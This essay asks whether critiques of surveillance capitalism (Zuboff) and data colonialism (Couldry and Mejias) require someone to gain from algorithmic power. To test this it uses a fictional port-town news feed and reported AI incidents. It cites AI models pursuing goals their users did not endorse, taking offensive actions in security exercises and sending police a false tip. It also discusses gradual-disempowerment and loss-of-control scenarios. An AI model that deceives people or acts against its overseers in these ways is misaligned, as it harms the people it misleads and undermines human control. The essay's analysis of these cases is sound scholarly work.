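# Whether critiques of surveillance capitalism and data colonialism presuppose a human beneficiary of algorithmic power

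## What the critiques claim and what counts as a beneficiary

Surveillance capitalism and data colonialism are two theories about the power that digital companies have over the people whose data they collect. They belong to a wider body of criticism that treats algorithms as tools by which firms, their owners or capital in general gain at other people's expense. Most critics had in view cases such as Google's and Facebook's advertising, where the gain was so obvious that hardly anyone needed to argue for it. As a result, it is unclear how much the theories depend on someone gaining. Critics might define algorithmic power as power from which somebody profits. Or they might use profit only to explain why firms build such systems, in which case they could still object to a system that profits nobody.

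The Harvard business scholar Shoshana Zuboff, in *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, describes an economic order in which companies turn private experience into data and sell predictions of behaviour to other businesses. In *Making data colonialism liveable*, the media scholars Couldry and Mejias (2019) argue that capital is now appropriating human life through data, much as colonial powers appropriated land five centuries ago, and they mean "colonialism" literally. Couldry and Mejias (2022) later compare their theory with Zuboff's and with Nick Srnicek's work on "platform capitalism", and find that all three stress the continuous extraction of economic value from human life.

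Marxist accounts use the same vocabulary but put more emphasis on impersonal compulsion, the pressure that markets put on everyone in them, including owners, without anyone giving an order. Theories of platform rent start from ownership of the infrastructure, and they make the beneficiary easiest to identify because someone receives the rent. In Yanis Varoufakis's account of "cloud rent", the owners of networked machines charge other businesses for access to users. McKenzie Wark writes of a "vectoralist class" that owns the means of storing, moving and using information.

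The difficulty arises with AI systems that act on unendorsed goals, meaning goals that their owner did not give them and would reject on learning of them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a closely related kind of conduct in which a model pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions, for instance by protecting another model or steering a human coworker. A person whom such a system deceives or steers is subject to algorithmic power in the ordinary sense. Critics usually ask next who is making money from this, but in these cases there may be no answer.

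### Ranking systems, foundation models and agents

A ranking system is software that selects which posts, products or search results a user sees, and in what order. In a common design, a statistical model trained on past behaviour estimates, for each candidate post, how likely this user is to click on it, comment on it and so on. A formula then adds up the estimates,

$$\text{score} = w_1 \cdot P(\text{click}) + w_2 \cdot P(\text{comment}) + \dots$$

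and the posts with the highest scores go to the top. The probabilities come from data. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ are usually somebody's choice, and they are where the company's aim (more reading, more conversation, more time in front of adverts) gets into the software.

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that the developer or its customers then adapt to many uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "general-purpose AI" for nearly the same thing. It estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which is one reason many companies build on somebody else's model.

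An AI agent is a system, now usually built on a foundation model, that plans and takes actions in several steps with little human direction. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents. To be counted, an agent had to work with little oversight, break a high-level objective into smaller ones, change things in its environment through software tools, and cope with vague instructions. In practice, this meant using tools at least three times without step-by-step instructions and being able to write to a computer as well as read from it. The index's example of a high-level objective is "make money", which is clearly an owner's aim. But an owner who approves of that objective may be appalled by one of the steps the agent takes to achieve it.

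Staufer and colleagues warn that words like "pursue" and "choose" are shorthand for computational processes and don't imply human-like intention. The same applies to "goal". In this sense, an agent acts on a goal if its steps vary with circumstances in ways that tend to bring the goal about. Claims about beneficiaries don't depend on whether the agent also experiences wanting the goal.

### Author, controller, beneficiary and the people acted on

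Any exercise of algorithmic power involves up to four roles. The author designed the arrangement or set its aim. The controller can in practice change or stop what the system does. The beneficiary is a person or group that gains, whether or not they planned or control anything. The people acted on are those whose behaviour, knowledge or prospects the system alters. When a company writes its own software, runs it and keeps the proceeds, it fills the first three roles, so people naturally talk about them as one.

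They need not go together, as an invented case shows. Imagine a local news feed in a port town. An engineer who has since left for another job wrote the ranking formula, and because she wanted neighbours to talk to one another she gave a click a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 5. A report on the council budget has a 20 per cent chance of a click from the average reader and a 1 per cent chance of a comment, so it scores 0.25. A rumour about burglaries near the docks has a 12 per cent chance of a click and a 6 per cent chance of a comment, and scores 0.42. The rumour goes to the top. (With equal weights the budget would have led, by 0.21 to 0.18.)

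The company that owns the feed acquired it in a bundle with other websites, and nobody there knows how it works. A contractor runs the servers, and only its staff can change the weights. As burglary rumours multiply, a shop that sells alarms gets more orders. A café by the docks loses its evening customers and closes.

The engineer is the author, the contractor is the controller and the alarm seller is the beneficiary. The people acted on include the readers and the café's owner, who may never have opened the feed. The legal owner has none of the four roles, unless the extra traffic brings in advertising money. It could sue the contractor or cancel the contract, which is a slow and indirect kind of control.

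Agents make these roles harder to assign. Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues documented depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A business that sells an agent built on one of these models can change the agent's instructions and tools, but another company controls the model itself. Human authorship can also become less direct. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, and notes that when several agents work together, the user is commonly another agent. A person may have started the chain of requests but may never have seen the one that did the damage. The people acted on may not know that an agent is involved, since most of the 30 do not disclose by default that they are AI.

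An AI system may also have no controller. The *International AI Safety Report* reserves the phrase "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. This definition concerns who can stop a system and leaves open who benefits while it runs.

By "gains", the critics mean advantages that come from what the system does to other people, as the alarm seller's orders come from the readers' fright. If every advantage counted, the readers of the port town's feed would be beneficiaries too, because they get free news, and it would be close to trivial that algorithmic power has a human beneficiary. A gain also has to be measured against some alternative. The alarm seller does better than it would have done under equal weights, which seems the right comparison if the complaint is about the weights. If the complaint is about the existence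 of news feeds, the comparison is with a town that has none, and the list of winners may be quite different.

### Where a beneficiary enters a critique

A critique can include a beneficiary in its definition of algorithmic power, its explanation of why that power arises and lasts, its account of the wrong done, or its remedy. Zuboff's essay includes one in all four, which makes it convenient for telling them apart.

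Zuboff defines instrumentarian power, her term for power that works by monitoring and modifying behaviour, by its purposes: "modification, prediction, monetization, and control". Only monetization clearly requires someone who gets the money, so a reader could remove it and keep a usable concept. Her definition of surveillance capitalism is harder to change this way. As Grácio (2024) reproduces it from her 2019 book, it includes "concentrations of wealth, knowledge, and power", and concentrated wealth must belong to someone. Building this gain into the definition protects the theory from one kind of counterexample, because a system that profits nobody doesn't count as surveillance capitalism. But the theory then no longer applies to the people such a system harms.

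The explanation, by contrast, makes a causal claim, so evidence can count against it. Zuboff calls the economic orientation the puppet master and technology the puppet. Couldry and Mejias likewise trace data collection to a drive to acquire resources from which capital can extract value. But a gain explains a system only if it reaches someone who can build the system or keep it going, or who has influence over those who can. In the port town, the gain reaches no such person. The engineer had never heard of the alarm seller, and the contractor would run the feed with or without the shop. It is easy to infer that a system exists because someone profits from it, and the inference is often harmless, since the party that profits from a platform is often the party that built it. When no gain explains why a system lasts, something else must, such as competition, neglect, or an inability to switch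 it off.

Zuboff argues that companies took things from people without asking, and that the resulting systems carry individuals along to "others' ends". This combines the complaint that people lose the power to decide for themselves with the complaint that somebody else profits. If the alarm seller had been out of stock all year and made nothing, the café would still have closed, and the readers would still have had a false picture of their town. Anyone who thinks the missing profit removes the whole problem must hold that profit was the whole problem, which is hard to defend. It is more plausible that profit makes the wrong worse or changes its kind, but that view needs its own argument.

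Remedies presuppose a beneficiary whenever they work by taking the gain away. Zuboff infers from the economic origin of surveillance capitalism that democracies can revise, constrain or even outlaw it. Couldry and Mejias want large-scale regulation of the extraction of value from personal data and have little interest in adjusting the algorithms behind news feeds. Such measures work only if someone is willing and able to act differently once the money stops. A tax on the alarm seller would leave the ranking formula unchanged. A tax on the feed's owner might work, if the owner then pressed the contractor to change the formula. An order to the contractor to change the weights would work regardless of who gained, or whether anyone did.

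So a critique may need a beneficiary in one of these places but not in another. For example, someone could hold that companies built behavioural advertising to make a profit, but that it would be just as wrong if it lost money.

### Four situations

How much strain a critique comes under depends on who gains and on what the owner wanted. Four situations, each harder for the critic than the one before, can all arise in the port town:

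- The owner intends the result and gains. It chose the weights because frightened readers stay longer and see more adverts.
- The owner gains from a result it did not intend. It wanted conversation, got fear, and found its advertising income going up.
- The owner loses but other people gain. Advertisers dislike the rumours and leave, while the alarm seller has its best year.
- No human gains. The readers have gone, the advertisers have gone, and automated accounts post rumours for other automated accounts to read.

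A company that owns a model may at first gain from it by accident. If the company then learns where the extra income comes from and leaves the weights unchanged, it has accepted the result, and the case looks much more like one of intent.

A case in which no human gains is hard to construct. Even in the deserted feed, the contractor presumably still collects its monthly fee. Showing that nobody gains requires ruling out suppliers, competitors, and lucky bystanders, while showing that no owner endorses what a system does requires looking only at the owner. Neither claim implies the other. If an agent leaks its owner's customer list, a rival benefits from something the owner does not endorse. An owner can also knowingly keep running a system that benefits nobody, including the owner, out of vanity or to avoid admitting a mistake.

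The difference matters for AI agents because the beneficiary a critic identifies often remains when an agent acts against its owner's wishes. Sometimes the agent is even pursuing a goal the owner gave it. In a 2026 assessment of incidents in which its models took offensive actions during cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic called the actions misaligned but found that the models were trying throughout to solve the exercises they had been given. An owner may well gain when a system reaches an assigned goal by means the owner would have forbidden.

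Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how an economy might come to serve no human at all. They separate this from the more familiar worry that AI will concentrate power in a few human hands. In their scenario, companies that insist on strict human oversight lose out to companies that hand decisions to AI systems, and human labour's share of income drifts towards zero. For some time, people might keep getting richer through shares or state transfers while losing their say over the economy. Eventually, almost all activity might go into computation "directed toward human-irrelevant goals". Kulveit and colleagues add that some AI systems may effectively own themselves, in which case the owner is not a human either. If such systems turned out to have interests, they might benefit even when no human did. This forecast is disputed, and *Why do we need social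 singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms behind it and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The model's task was to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. It is hard to see who could have gained from the tip, but Anthropic presumably had some use for the exercise that produced it. Whether the case lacks a beneficiary therefore depends on whether one judges the tip alone or the whole run.

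## Google's search logs and Zuboff's account of surveillance capitalism

The theory of surveillance capitalism rests on Google's early history, in which the beneficiaries are easy to identify. Between 2001 and 2004, the company's revenue rose more than thirtyfold as it learned to use records of people's searches to sell advertising. Zuboff gives the fullest account in *The Discovery of Behavioral Surplus*, the third chapter of her book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019).

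### From search logs to advertising

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, two Stanford graduate students, founded Google in 1998. Besides the search terms, Google's logs recorded each query's spelling and phrasing, the results the person clicked on, how long they stayed and where they were. At first Google stored this data haphazardly and did not use it. Amit Patel, another Stanford student, usually gets credit for noticing that the logs amounted to a "broad sensor of human behavior".

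Google's engineers began feeding the logs back into the search engine. If thousands of people type a misspelt name and then immediately type it again correctly, the engine can learn to suggest the correction. Zuboff calls this the "behavioural value reinvestment cycle", because all the value in the data went back to users as better search. She describes a balance of power in which people depended on the search engine about as much as it depended on them.

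The cycle earned Google almost nothing. Apple could sell someone an iPod and then improve it, but Google had no product to charge users for. Its revenue came from licensing deals with portals such as Yahoo and from a few adverts linked to search terms. The founders disliked advertising, and in a 1998 paper they had predicted that search engines funded by it would be biased towards advertisers and against consumers. The AdWords team, which handled Google's adverts, had only seven members.

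The dot-com boom collapsed in April 2000. Some of Google's investors threatened to withdraw their support, and its two leading venture capitalists, John Doerr and Michael Moritz, thought the founders were moving too slowly. (The book dates the change of course to late 2000, while the Zuboff essay cited earlier dates the investor pressure to 2001.) Page and Brin told the AdWords team to find ways to make more money. Page also wanted Google, rather than advertisers, to choose which searches an advert would appear beside.

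A rival company, Overture, already auctioned places on the results page. Google's improvement was to rank adverts by what each was likely to earn, which meant multiplying the advertiser's price by an estimate of its own:

$$\text{expected revenue per showing} = \text{price per click} \times P(\text{click})$$

Suppose a hotel offers $1.00 per click and 1 per cent of searchers would click on its advert, while a hostel offers 40 cents and 4 per cent would click. A thousand showings would earn Google $10 from the hotel and $16 from the hostel, so the hostel gets the better place although it bid less. Google loses money when it estimates either probability wrongly, and the search logs made its estimates accurate.

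In 2003 three of Google's computer scientists applied for a patent on a more ambitious method, which would build profiles of individual users from their searches, the pages they read and the behaviour of other users. An advert for prostate cancer screening, for example, might then go only to profiles marked male and 45 or over. The inventors noted that people did not always supply such information, sometimes because of "privacy considerations", and explained how the system could infer it anyway. This is the best evidence in Zuboff's chapter that Google knew it was overriding people's choices, because the inventors treat withheld information as a technical obstacle.

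Google's revenue was $86 million in 2001, its first profitable year, then $347 million in 2002 and $1.5 billion in 2003. The book gives $3.5 billion for 2004, while the essay gives $3.2 billion. Both give an increase of 3,590 per cent, which fits the lower figure.

Zuboff credits this entire increase to the discovery of behavioural surplus, but the figures can't establish that. Over the same period Google began charging by the click, built auctions that could handle hundreds of thousands of advertisers, and started placing adverts on other companies' websites, a business worth a million dollars a day by 2004. Better predictions probably made each of these more profitable, but nobody knows how much they contributed to the increase.

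The gain does help explain why the system arose. It went to people who could build the system or withhold money from it, as the alarm seller in the port town could not. Doerr and Moritz had invested and wanted a return. Page was haunted by the example of Nikola Tesla, an inventor who died poor. The founders and their engineers created the system, and the founders also controlled it. The founders and their investors gained, along with advertisers whose adverts now reached people more likely to buy. The system acted on users, though they still got a good search engine for free.

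### From experience to a market in future behaviour

Zuboff generalises from this history. A company records some part of people's experience as data. It uses some of the data to improve its service, and Zuboff calls the rest behavioural surplus. Machine-learning systems turn the surplus into "prediction products", estimates of what people will do "now, soon, and later". The company sells these in what she calls behavioural futures markets, first to advertisers and later to insurers, retailers and others with an interest in what people do next.

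In Zuboff's account, users are the source of the raw material from which Google makes its product, predictions. They are not customers, because they pay nothing, or workers, because they earn nothing. Zuboff also rejects the popular saying that users are the product. Because the product is the prediction, Google can claim that it does not sell personal data. A company that collects data with permission, and only to improve what it offers, practises capitalism but not surveillance capitalism. This distinction works only if one can tell the data a service needs from the data left over.

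Competition speeds up this cycle. Buyers prefer accurate predictions, and accuracy depends on the amount of data, so each company has to gather more. Zuboff calls this pressure the "extraction imperative". But even a vast record of web searches reveals little about how someone drives or sleeps, so companies also look for more varied data, under what she calls the "prediction imperative". They extend collection from the browser to cars, homes and streets, and to more intimate data about a person's voice, gait and mood.

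The last step turns knowledge into power. The surest way to predict behaviour is to shape it, and Zuboff calls the methods for doing so "economies of action". Under Google's formula, a company can earn more by raising the probability of a click as well as by estimating it more accurately. Her clearest example is Pokémon Go, a mobile game that began inside Google and sent players hunting for virtual creatures in real places. Restaurants and shops paid to have players sent to them.

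How well these methods work in general is less certain. Part of the evidence is what practitioners told Zuboff. The chief data scientist of a drugstore chain, for example, said that changing the behaviour of even 5 per cent of people meant that those people had lost some self-control. People who sell influence have a reason to exaggerate it. Still, advertisers will pay for a shift of a few per cent, so the business does not depend on controlling anyone completely.

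A company that can both monitor and modify behaviour in this way has instrumentarian power. In the excerpt *All-seeing glass eye*, Zuboff uses the name "Big Other" for the network of sensors, devices and software through which this power works. The network records people and acts on them. She chose the name to contrast it with Orwell's Big Brother. Totalitarian rulers used violence and wanted to possess people's souls, whereas the companies have no doctrine to teach and do not care what anyone believes.

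Zuboff calls this attitude "radical indifference" and traces it to B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who wanted to study behaviour without reference to inner life. A system built on these lines treats a message written in grief as data like any other. The message's meaning to the person who wrote it matters only where it helps to predict what that person will do.

### Why the puppet master matters

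In 2009 the public learned that Google kept search histories indefinitely. When asked about this, Eric Schmidt, then the chief executive, said that "search engines including Google do retain this information for some time". Zuboff answers that it is surveillance capitalism, not search engines, that retains the information. She objects that Schmidt made a company's policy sound like a property of a kind of machine. The same idea underlies her image of technology as a puppet and the economic orientation as its master.

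In her own history, Zuboff names the people Schmidt left out. According to Douglas Edwards, a former Google executive whom she cites, Page and Brin were "hawks" about capturing and keeping data. Page opposed anything that might draw attention to this practice, and even tried to end an annual conference at which Google summarised the year's search trends. It is a little odd, then, that when Zuboff corrects Schmidt, she replaces the search engine with an economic order and still does not name anyone who made the decision.

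Zuboff's reason for insisting that people chose to retain search data is political. If search engines retained data by nature, a legislature would have nothing to discuss, but people can overrule a decision that other people made. In John Naughton's 2019 interview with her, *'The goal is to automate us'*, she calls surveillance capitalism "a human creation" that "lives in history, not in technological inevitability".

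Zuboff has good historical grounds for saying that other arrangements were possible. In 1996 and 1997, participants in workshops at the US Federal Trade Commission discussed giving users control of their personal information by default. Advertisers fought this and set up an association to regulate themselves instead. In June 2000, the Clinton administration banned cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a returning browser, from all federal websites.

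The opening of Zuboff's book, in the extract *The Definite Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, also describes the Aware Home, which engineers at Georgia Tech designed in 2000. They filled a house with sensors but planned to keep all the data on the occupants' wearable computers, under the occupants' control. By 2018 the Nest thermostat, a Google product, did many of the same things but sent its data to Google's servers.

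These cases show that technology does not determine its own use, but they don't show that an economic aim always does. Zuboff takes the phrase "economic orientation" from the sociologist Max Weber, who wrote that modern technological development had been "so largely" directed towards profit. In her version, technology in a modern capitalist society "was, is, and always will be" an expression of economic objectives. The Aware Home and Google's search logs, in the years when nobody there had a use for them, look like counterexamples. She could reply that the Aware Home stayed in the laboratory while Nest went on sale, but that argument is about which technologies spread, a narrower claim than that technology always expresses economic objectives.

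Zuboff's political conclusion doesn't need the stronger claim. A legislature can order a company to delete its logs whether the company kept them for money, out of curiosity or by mistake. But the conclusion does need someone to be in control of the system, because people can make things they can't stop. Someone who writes a computer worm that spreads from machine to machine may afterwards be as unable to recall it as anyone else. Democracies can outlaw the indefinite keeping of search histories because Google is able to delete them. The need for a controller is easy to miss in Google's case, since the people who made the system were also running it.

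### Interests, laws of motion and the missing brother

It is harder to say who or what the puppet master is. In many places Zuboff means people, or at least parties with interests. She writes of complex systems "and the interests that author them", and of the "others' ends" they serve. In the chapter on Google she calls commercial surveillance a "specifically constructed human choice".

Elsewhere the master is impersonal. In the book's version of the metaphor, the master is surveillance capitalism's "economic imperatives". The essay adds that "laws of motion" compel surveillance capitalism, a phrase that historians of capitalism borrowed from Newton to describe pressures such as the need to reinvest and raise productivity. Zuboff writes that Google "enslaved itself to the extraction imperative". She also compares asking such companies for privacy to asking a giraffe to shorten its neck, which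 suggests that it would be as strange to blame the companies as to blame a giraffe for having a long neck.

Zuboff's famous phrase "no brother here of any kind" is weaker evidence for the impersonal reading than it looks. In context, she is describing the absence of a relationship, not claiming that nobody stands behind the apparatus. Unlike Big Brother, Big Other does not want to be loved and has no interest in anyone's feelings. An apparatus that indifferent can still have shareholders, and in the same passage she calls Big Other a puppet and surveillance capitalism its master.

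The laws of motion are harder to reconcile with human choice, because a company with no alternative is a poor example of it. The most natural solution is to place choice and compulsion at different times. Page and Brin chose in the emergency after the crash, and later companies faced a market where everyone had to do the same. Zuboff (2022), in *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?*, leans this way. Drawing on sociological work about institutions, she describes an established order as one that routines sustain without anyone having to mobilise people for it repeatedly.

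Dividing the history like this only partly helps. The founders chose under heavy pressure from investors, so there was already some compulsion at the start. Zuboff says nobody will ever know what other sources of revenue Google might have found. Companies also still had some choice years later. Apple pledged to abstain from many of the practices she describes, and she explains that it could do so because it sold physical and digital products and was under less pressure to chase surveillance revenue. A company whose revenue came entirely from advertising had less choice. How much a company is compelled therefore seems to depend on where its money comes from.

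Compulsion also changes the sense in which the theory requires a beneficiary. If two search companies each double the data they collect to keep up with the other, and their predictions improve equally, neither takes business from the other, but both pay for twice as much storage. Unless advertisers pay more than before, the companies are worse off, and users are watched more closely. Yet neither company can safely go back alone, because it would lose customers to the other. Explaining why the surveillance lasts therefore requires firms that would lose by stopping, but those firms may be no better off than if both had held back. Marxist critics go further and treat this kind of pressure as capitalism's normal condition.

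The difference had little practical importance in Google's case because the company kept making money. Targeted advertising brought in 89 per cent of the 2016 revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Even when Zuboff describes the result as an "accidental dystopia" that citizens did not choose, she adds that private surveillance capital owns and operates it. In her theory, someone always owns the system, even if nobody planned the whole outcome.

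### Artificial intelligence as more of the same

In December 2025 Zuboff told the Spanish newspaper *El País* that AI is surveillance capitalism continuing to expand. The idea was already in her 2022 paper, where she objects to treating control over AI as a crisis separate from disinformation or the loss of privacy. She sees them all as effects of the same economic operations. In her account, companies turned human behaviour into a commodity, then used the proceeds and the data to concentrate computing power and expertise in their own hands, which led to their dominance in AI.

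This claim about the industry's origins is plausible for Google, which by some descriptions has been developing artificial intelligence since at least 2003 and had search logs to learn from. It fits less well with Zuboff's own 2019 distinction between surveillance capitalism and ordinary capitalism. By that test, a developer that charged people to use a model, collected their data only with permission and used it only to improve the model would be practising ordinary capitalism. To call it surveillance capitalism, one would have to show that it collected data without permission or used it for other purposes.

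The statement explains still less about what a particular AI system does. Commercial pressure might explain why Anthropic ran the exercise in which a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, but it doesn't explain the tip itself. If technology always expresses the objectives of the people who direct it, either the tip expressed one of Anthropic's objectives or the rule has exceptions. The second seems much more likely. A defender of the theory could reply that economic objectives explain why such systems exist and why companies release them before they understand them well. That is reasonable, but it still means that the systems do some things that no one directing them intended.

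### What remains if nobody gains

The market in future behaviour presupposes someone who gains, or at least expects to. A company would not sell predictions for long if it gained nothing from the sales, although the buyer may well be disappointed. The imperatives presuppose companies that would suffer by falling behind. Behavioural surplus presupposes less, because it is defined as data beyond what improving the service requires, and a company could collect such data for years without earning anything from it. Google might have done so if Patel and his colleagues had found nothing in the logs.

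Zuboff's account of the wrong depends less on gain than the book's tone suggests. Discussing the proposal that companies should pay people for their data, she calls it "obscene" to reduce the harm to the missing fee. If the wrong lay in other people keeping the money, a fee would partly correct it. She says the essence of the exploitation is turning lives into data "for the sake of others' improved control of us". Those "others" exercise control, whether or not they also profit. A government agency that ran such a system at a loss, and never found a use for what it collected, would still control people in the way she objects to.

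Her argument about decision rights works similarly. She uses "decision right" to mean the power to choose whether to disclose something or keep it secret. She argues that surveillance capitalism has redistributed privacy instead of eroding it, because companies now make choices that used to belong to individuals. This describes Google's 2003 patent well, since a user declined to give her age and the company decided to work it out. The wrong was complete at that point, before anyone had shown her an advert.

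But "redistributed" implies that someone received what another person lost. Suppose that an AI agent, against its owner's instructions, infers from a woman's messages that she is pregnant and tells her colleagues. She can no longer choose whether to tell them, and nobody else has acquired that choice. Her privacy has been eroded, in the sense that Zuboff calls misleading. The woman has lost what Zuboff calls a decision right, but Zuboff's account of where such rights go does not apply.

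Radical indifference needs neither a beneficiary nor a controller. A program that scores people on what they do and ignores what they mean by it is equally indifferent whether or not anyone profits from it or supervises it. Indifference alone isn't much of an objection, since a bathroom scale is indifferent too, but it becomes one when the scores decide what happens to people. In one of Zuboff's examples, an insurer has a car's engine shut down because a payment is late. A driver on her way to hospital would have no one to explain herself to, even if the insurer lost money on every policy.

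Another of the essay's arguments, about reciprocity, becomes stronger if nobody gains. Earlier industrial companies depended on the public as workers and customers, which gave the public some power over them. General Motors employed 735,000 people in 1965, the year its market value peaked. By the end of 2016, Google was worth more than twice as much and had never employed more than 75,000. Zuboff also recalls the American colonists who refused to buy British goods after the Stamp Act of 1765. A boycott works by costing somebody money. It would be useless against a system that earned nobody anything, and the people affected would have to find whoever could switch it off.

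## Couldry and Mejias on the taking of data as colonialism

Zuboff draws comparisons from colonial history, such as the American boycott of British goods. Couldry and Mejias think colonialism never ended, and that after land and labour it is now taking data. In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), they add that the taking is continuous and done for profit.

### How daily life becomes a resource

The novelist Sally Rooney kept fainting because she forgot to drink water, so she started using an app that reminds its users to drink and tracks their progress. Couldry and Mejias use her story to show what changes when people do ordinary things through software. A function of her body now relies on distant infrastructure, and other people can profit from it.

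They call this kind of arrangement a data relation, meaning a relation between a person and an institution that makes the person's activity available as data. They expect data relations to become as normal as labour relations. Couldry told Alves and Morato, in *Interview with Nick Couldry*, that the idea draws on the Marxist theorist Moishe Postone, who put abstraction at the centre of Marx's theory. Employers can buy labour on a market because very different kinds of work are all counted there as hours at a price. A data relation similarly turns a chat or a night's sleep into records that a company can process, though people don't have to be at work to supply them.

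A single record is worth almost nothing until someone combines it with others, which takes a large industry. Couldry and Mejias call this industry the social quantification sector. It includes the makers of phones and "smart" fridges, platforms such as Facebook and WeChat, data brokers such as Acxiom, and companies such as Netflix and Uber, which need data about social life to function. Ordinary businesses outside the sector collect data too. Logistics firms were using databases to coordinate production across continents decades before social media existed.

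### What makes it colonial

Couldry and Mejias use the word "colonialism" literally. They identify colonialism by its function, which is to dispossess people of resources on a vast scale and rearrange social life so that the dispossession seems natural. They think this function has stayed the same while the methods have changed, but they don't mean that using a phone is like living under conquest. Arun (2025) points out in *‘Data Colonialism’ and the Political Economy of Big Tech* that in their second book, *Data Grab* (2024), they write of a "new colonialism" and disclaim a "literal comparison" with the old one.

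Much of their evidence concerns how colonisers made taking look normal. In Truthout's *AI Companies Want to Colonize Our Data. Here’s How We Stop Them*, they recall that the British treated Australia as *terra nullius*, land belonging to no one, although people had lived there for millennia. They see a parallel when companies describe data as "exhaust" that is there for the taking. They also compare online terms and conditions to the *Requerimiento*, a Spanish proclamation that told indigenous people, in a language they did not understand, to submit or be dispossessed.

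Couldry and Mejias find the most candid justification for colonial conquest in the work of Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist. Schmitt admitted that the conquests did not follow existing law, but he argued that Europeans gained title to the land they "discovered" because they were more rational than its inhabitants. He took Europeans' scientific maps as proof. Couldry and Mejias see a parallel in the belief that only the mass processing of data can produce a higher kind of knowledge. Anyone who accepts this belief has a reason to give companies access to everything people do.

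### Rogue companies or a whole economy

Couldry and Mejias mainly criticize Zuboff for making a general change in capitalism look like the misconduct of "rogue surveillance capitalists". In *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* (2021), they add that she treats surveillance capitalism as a recent American deviation, after which capitalism could return to an unproblematic path. They instead look back five centuries to the colonial profits that helped make industrial capitalism possible. They also give China as large a role in their account as the West.

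The charge of narrowness is partly unfair, since Zuboff follows surveillance capitalism into cars, homes and insurance. Couldry and Mejias disagree with her more deeply about whether the economy would be acceptable without surveillance capitalism. If Netflix collected viewing records with permission and used them only to recommend films, it would count as ordinary capitalism by Zuboff's test. Couldry and Mejias would still place it in the social quantification sector, and they think consent is irrelevant when monitoring never stops.

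Widening the critique to cover more kinds of company makes it harder to say who gains. Zuboff can name Google's founders and investors as beneficiaries, but a haulage company that tracks its drivers because its competitors do may earn no more than it did before.

### From capital to elites

In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), the beneficiary is usually capital, and profit is part of the definition of data. A shopping list on paper is not data in the book's sense, but the same list in Google's Keep app is, because an outside infrastructure stores it and it is "destined" for the generation of profit. The book adds that data converts life into "value for a third party". This definition requires that someone aim to make a profit, but not that they make one. If a company recorded its users for ten years and then went bankrupt, its records would still have been data.

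By 2024, Couldry and Mejias identify the beneficiaries as people. In an interview with D'Alton for the *LSE Review of Books*, they define data colonialism as a social order based on an attempt to seize the world's resources "for the benefit of elites". An attempt can fail, so this definition also depends more on an aim than on a result. But it specifies who is meant to benefit, which "capital" leaves open. Capital can mean the people who own companies or the process of investing money to make more of it, and that process might continue with few people involved.

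Couldry and Mejias put less weight on money in other statements. A short definition that the Berkman Klein Center (2024) quotes from a podcast mentions only "the appropriation of human life" through data and names no beneficiary. Writing about Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency in February 2025, they said that "surveillance capitalism" can no longer explain what is happening, because the point is "not merely to make money" (Berkman Klein Center, *Data Colonialism Comes Home To The US*, 2025). In August 2026 Mejias told the Turkish foundation İLKE Vakfı that data colonialism has two aims, wealth for a small elite and new forms of social control.

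People speak loosely in interviews and podcasts, so these are weak evidence that a theory has changed. Still, adding social control matters, because a government that tracked migrants at a loss would fit the 2026 definition much better than the 2019 one. Someone would still be using the system on other people, but would not have to profit from it.

In the interview with D'Alton, Couldry and Mejias also concede that some of the platforms' effects were not part of anyone's plan. They say that the people who run platforms have become adept at dividing the public into hostile groups, originally to make advertising easier to target, but that the system "has spiralled out of control" because it rewards sensational misinformation. They don't say that nobody gains from these effects, since the same system also increases the time people spend on the platforms. A platform's owner can therefore profit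 from a result it did not intend, as in the port town.

### Violence, sunlight and pension funds

Critics have objected that the comparison plays down the violence of colonialism. Segura and Waisbord, to whom Couldry and Mejias replied in 2021, argued that platforms don't use brutal physical force and that "data extractivism" is a better name for what they do. Couldry and Mejias accept the difference, and they write in their book that data relations are not a new slavery. But they answer that colonisers always used several methods, and that legal and scientific ones replaced much of the violence as colonial rule developed. In the interview with Alves and Morato, Couldry added that companies seldom need violence because centuries of capitalism have trained people to accept terms they can't negotiate. He does count it as violence when poor workers have to look at obscene and violent images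 all day to clean up platforms.

This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory depend heavily on function. If violence is only one method among several, then only the function of the taking can make data collection colonial. In 2024 Couldry and Mejias described that function simply as "to extract, to dispossess". In 2026 Mejias included creating wealth "for yourself as a coloniser". The 2026 description implies that colonialism can exist without violence but not without a beneficiary, which seems strange. The 2024 description avoids this result because it doesn't require a beneficiary.

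Historians and other critics also worry that the theory loses detail. Halpern, in *Uneven development*, cautions against broad analogies between past empires and present platforms, and *More than Extraction* calls for an account that distinguishes between processes of dispossession. In reply to similar criticism, Couldry and Mejias argue that companies promote data collection as a universal good, so its opponents need a general theory too. They deny that such a theory has to treat every country alike.

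A different objection is that taking data uses nothing up. Google made this point in January 2019, a day after France fined it $57 million over privacy, by saying that data is more like sunlight than oil. Couldry and Mejias call this an illusion that ignores privacy. They also reject the comparison with oil, since oil occurs naturally and data exists only because companies have arranged people's lives to produce it.

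Google is right that copying differs from seizing. A farmer who loses a field can no longer plant it, while someone whose search history a company copies can still remember what she searched for. So if she has lost anything, it must be something other than the data. Couldry and Mejias say that she loses part of the "space of the self", the basic integrity a person needs to be free at all, and that continuous monitoring damages it. They don't discuss a consequence of this answer. A settler gains the same field that the farmer loses, but what a company gains by copying data is different from what the person loses, so one can occur without the other.

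The historian Quinn Slobodian objects in The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung* that many users gain. He says that critics ignore the real pleasure people get from their devices. He also points out that more than half of Americans have a stake in the big technology companies, directly or through pensions and other funds, so many users are "exploited and beneficiaries" at once. Users also often need someone else to tell them that a company is harvesting their data, whereas colonized people could hardly fail to notice colonial rule.

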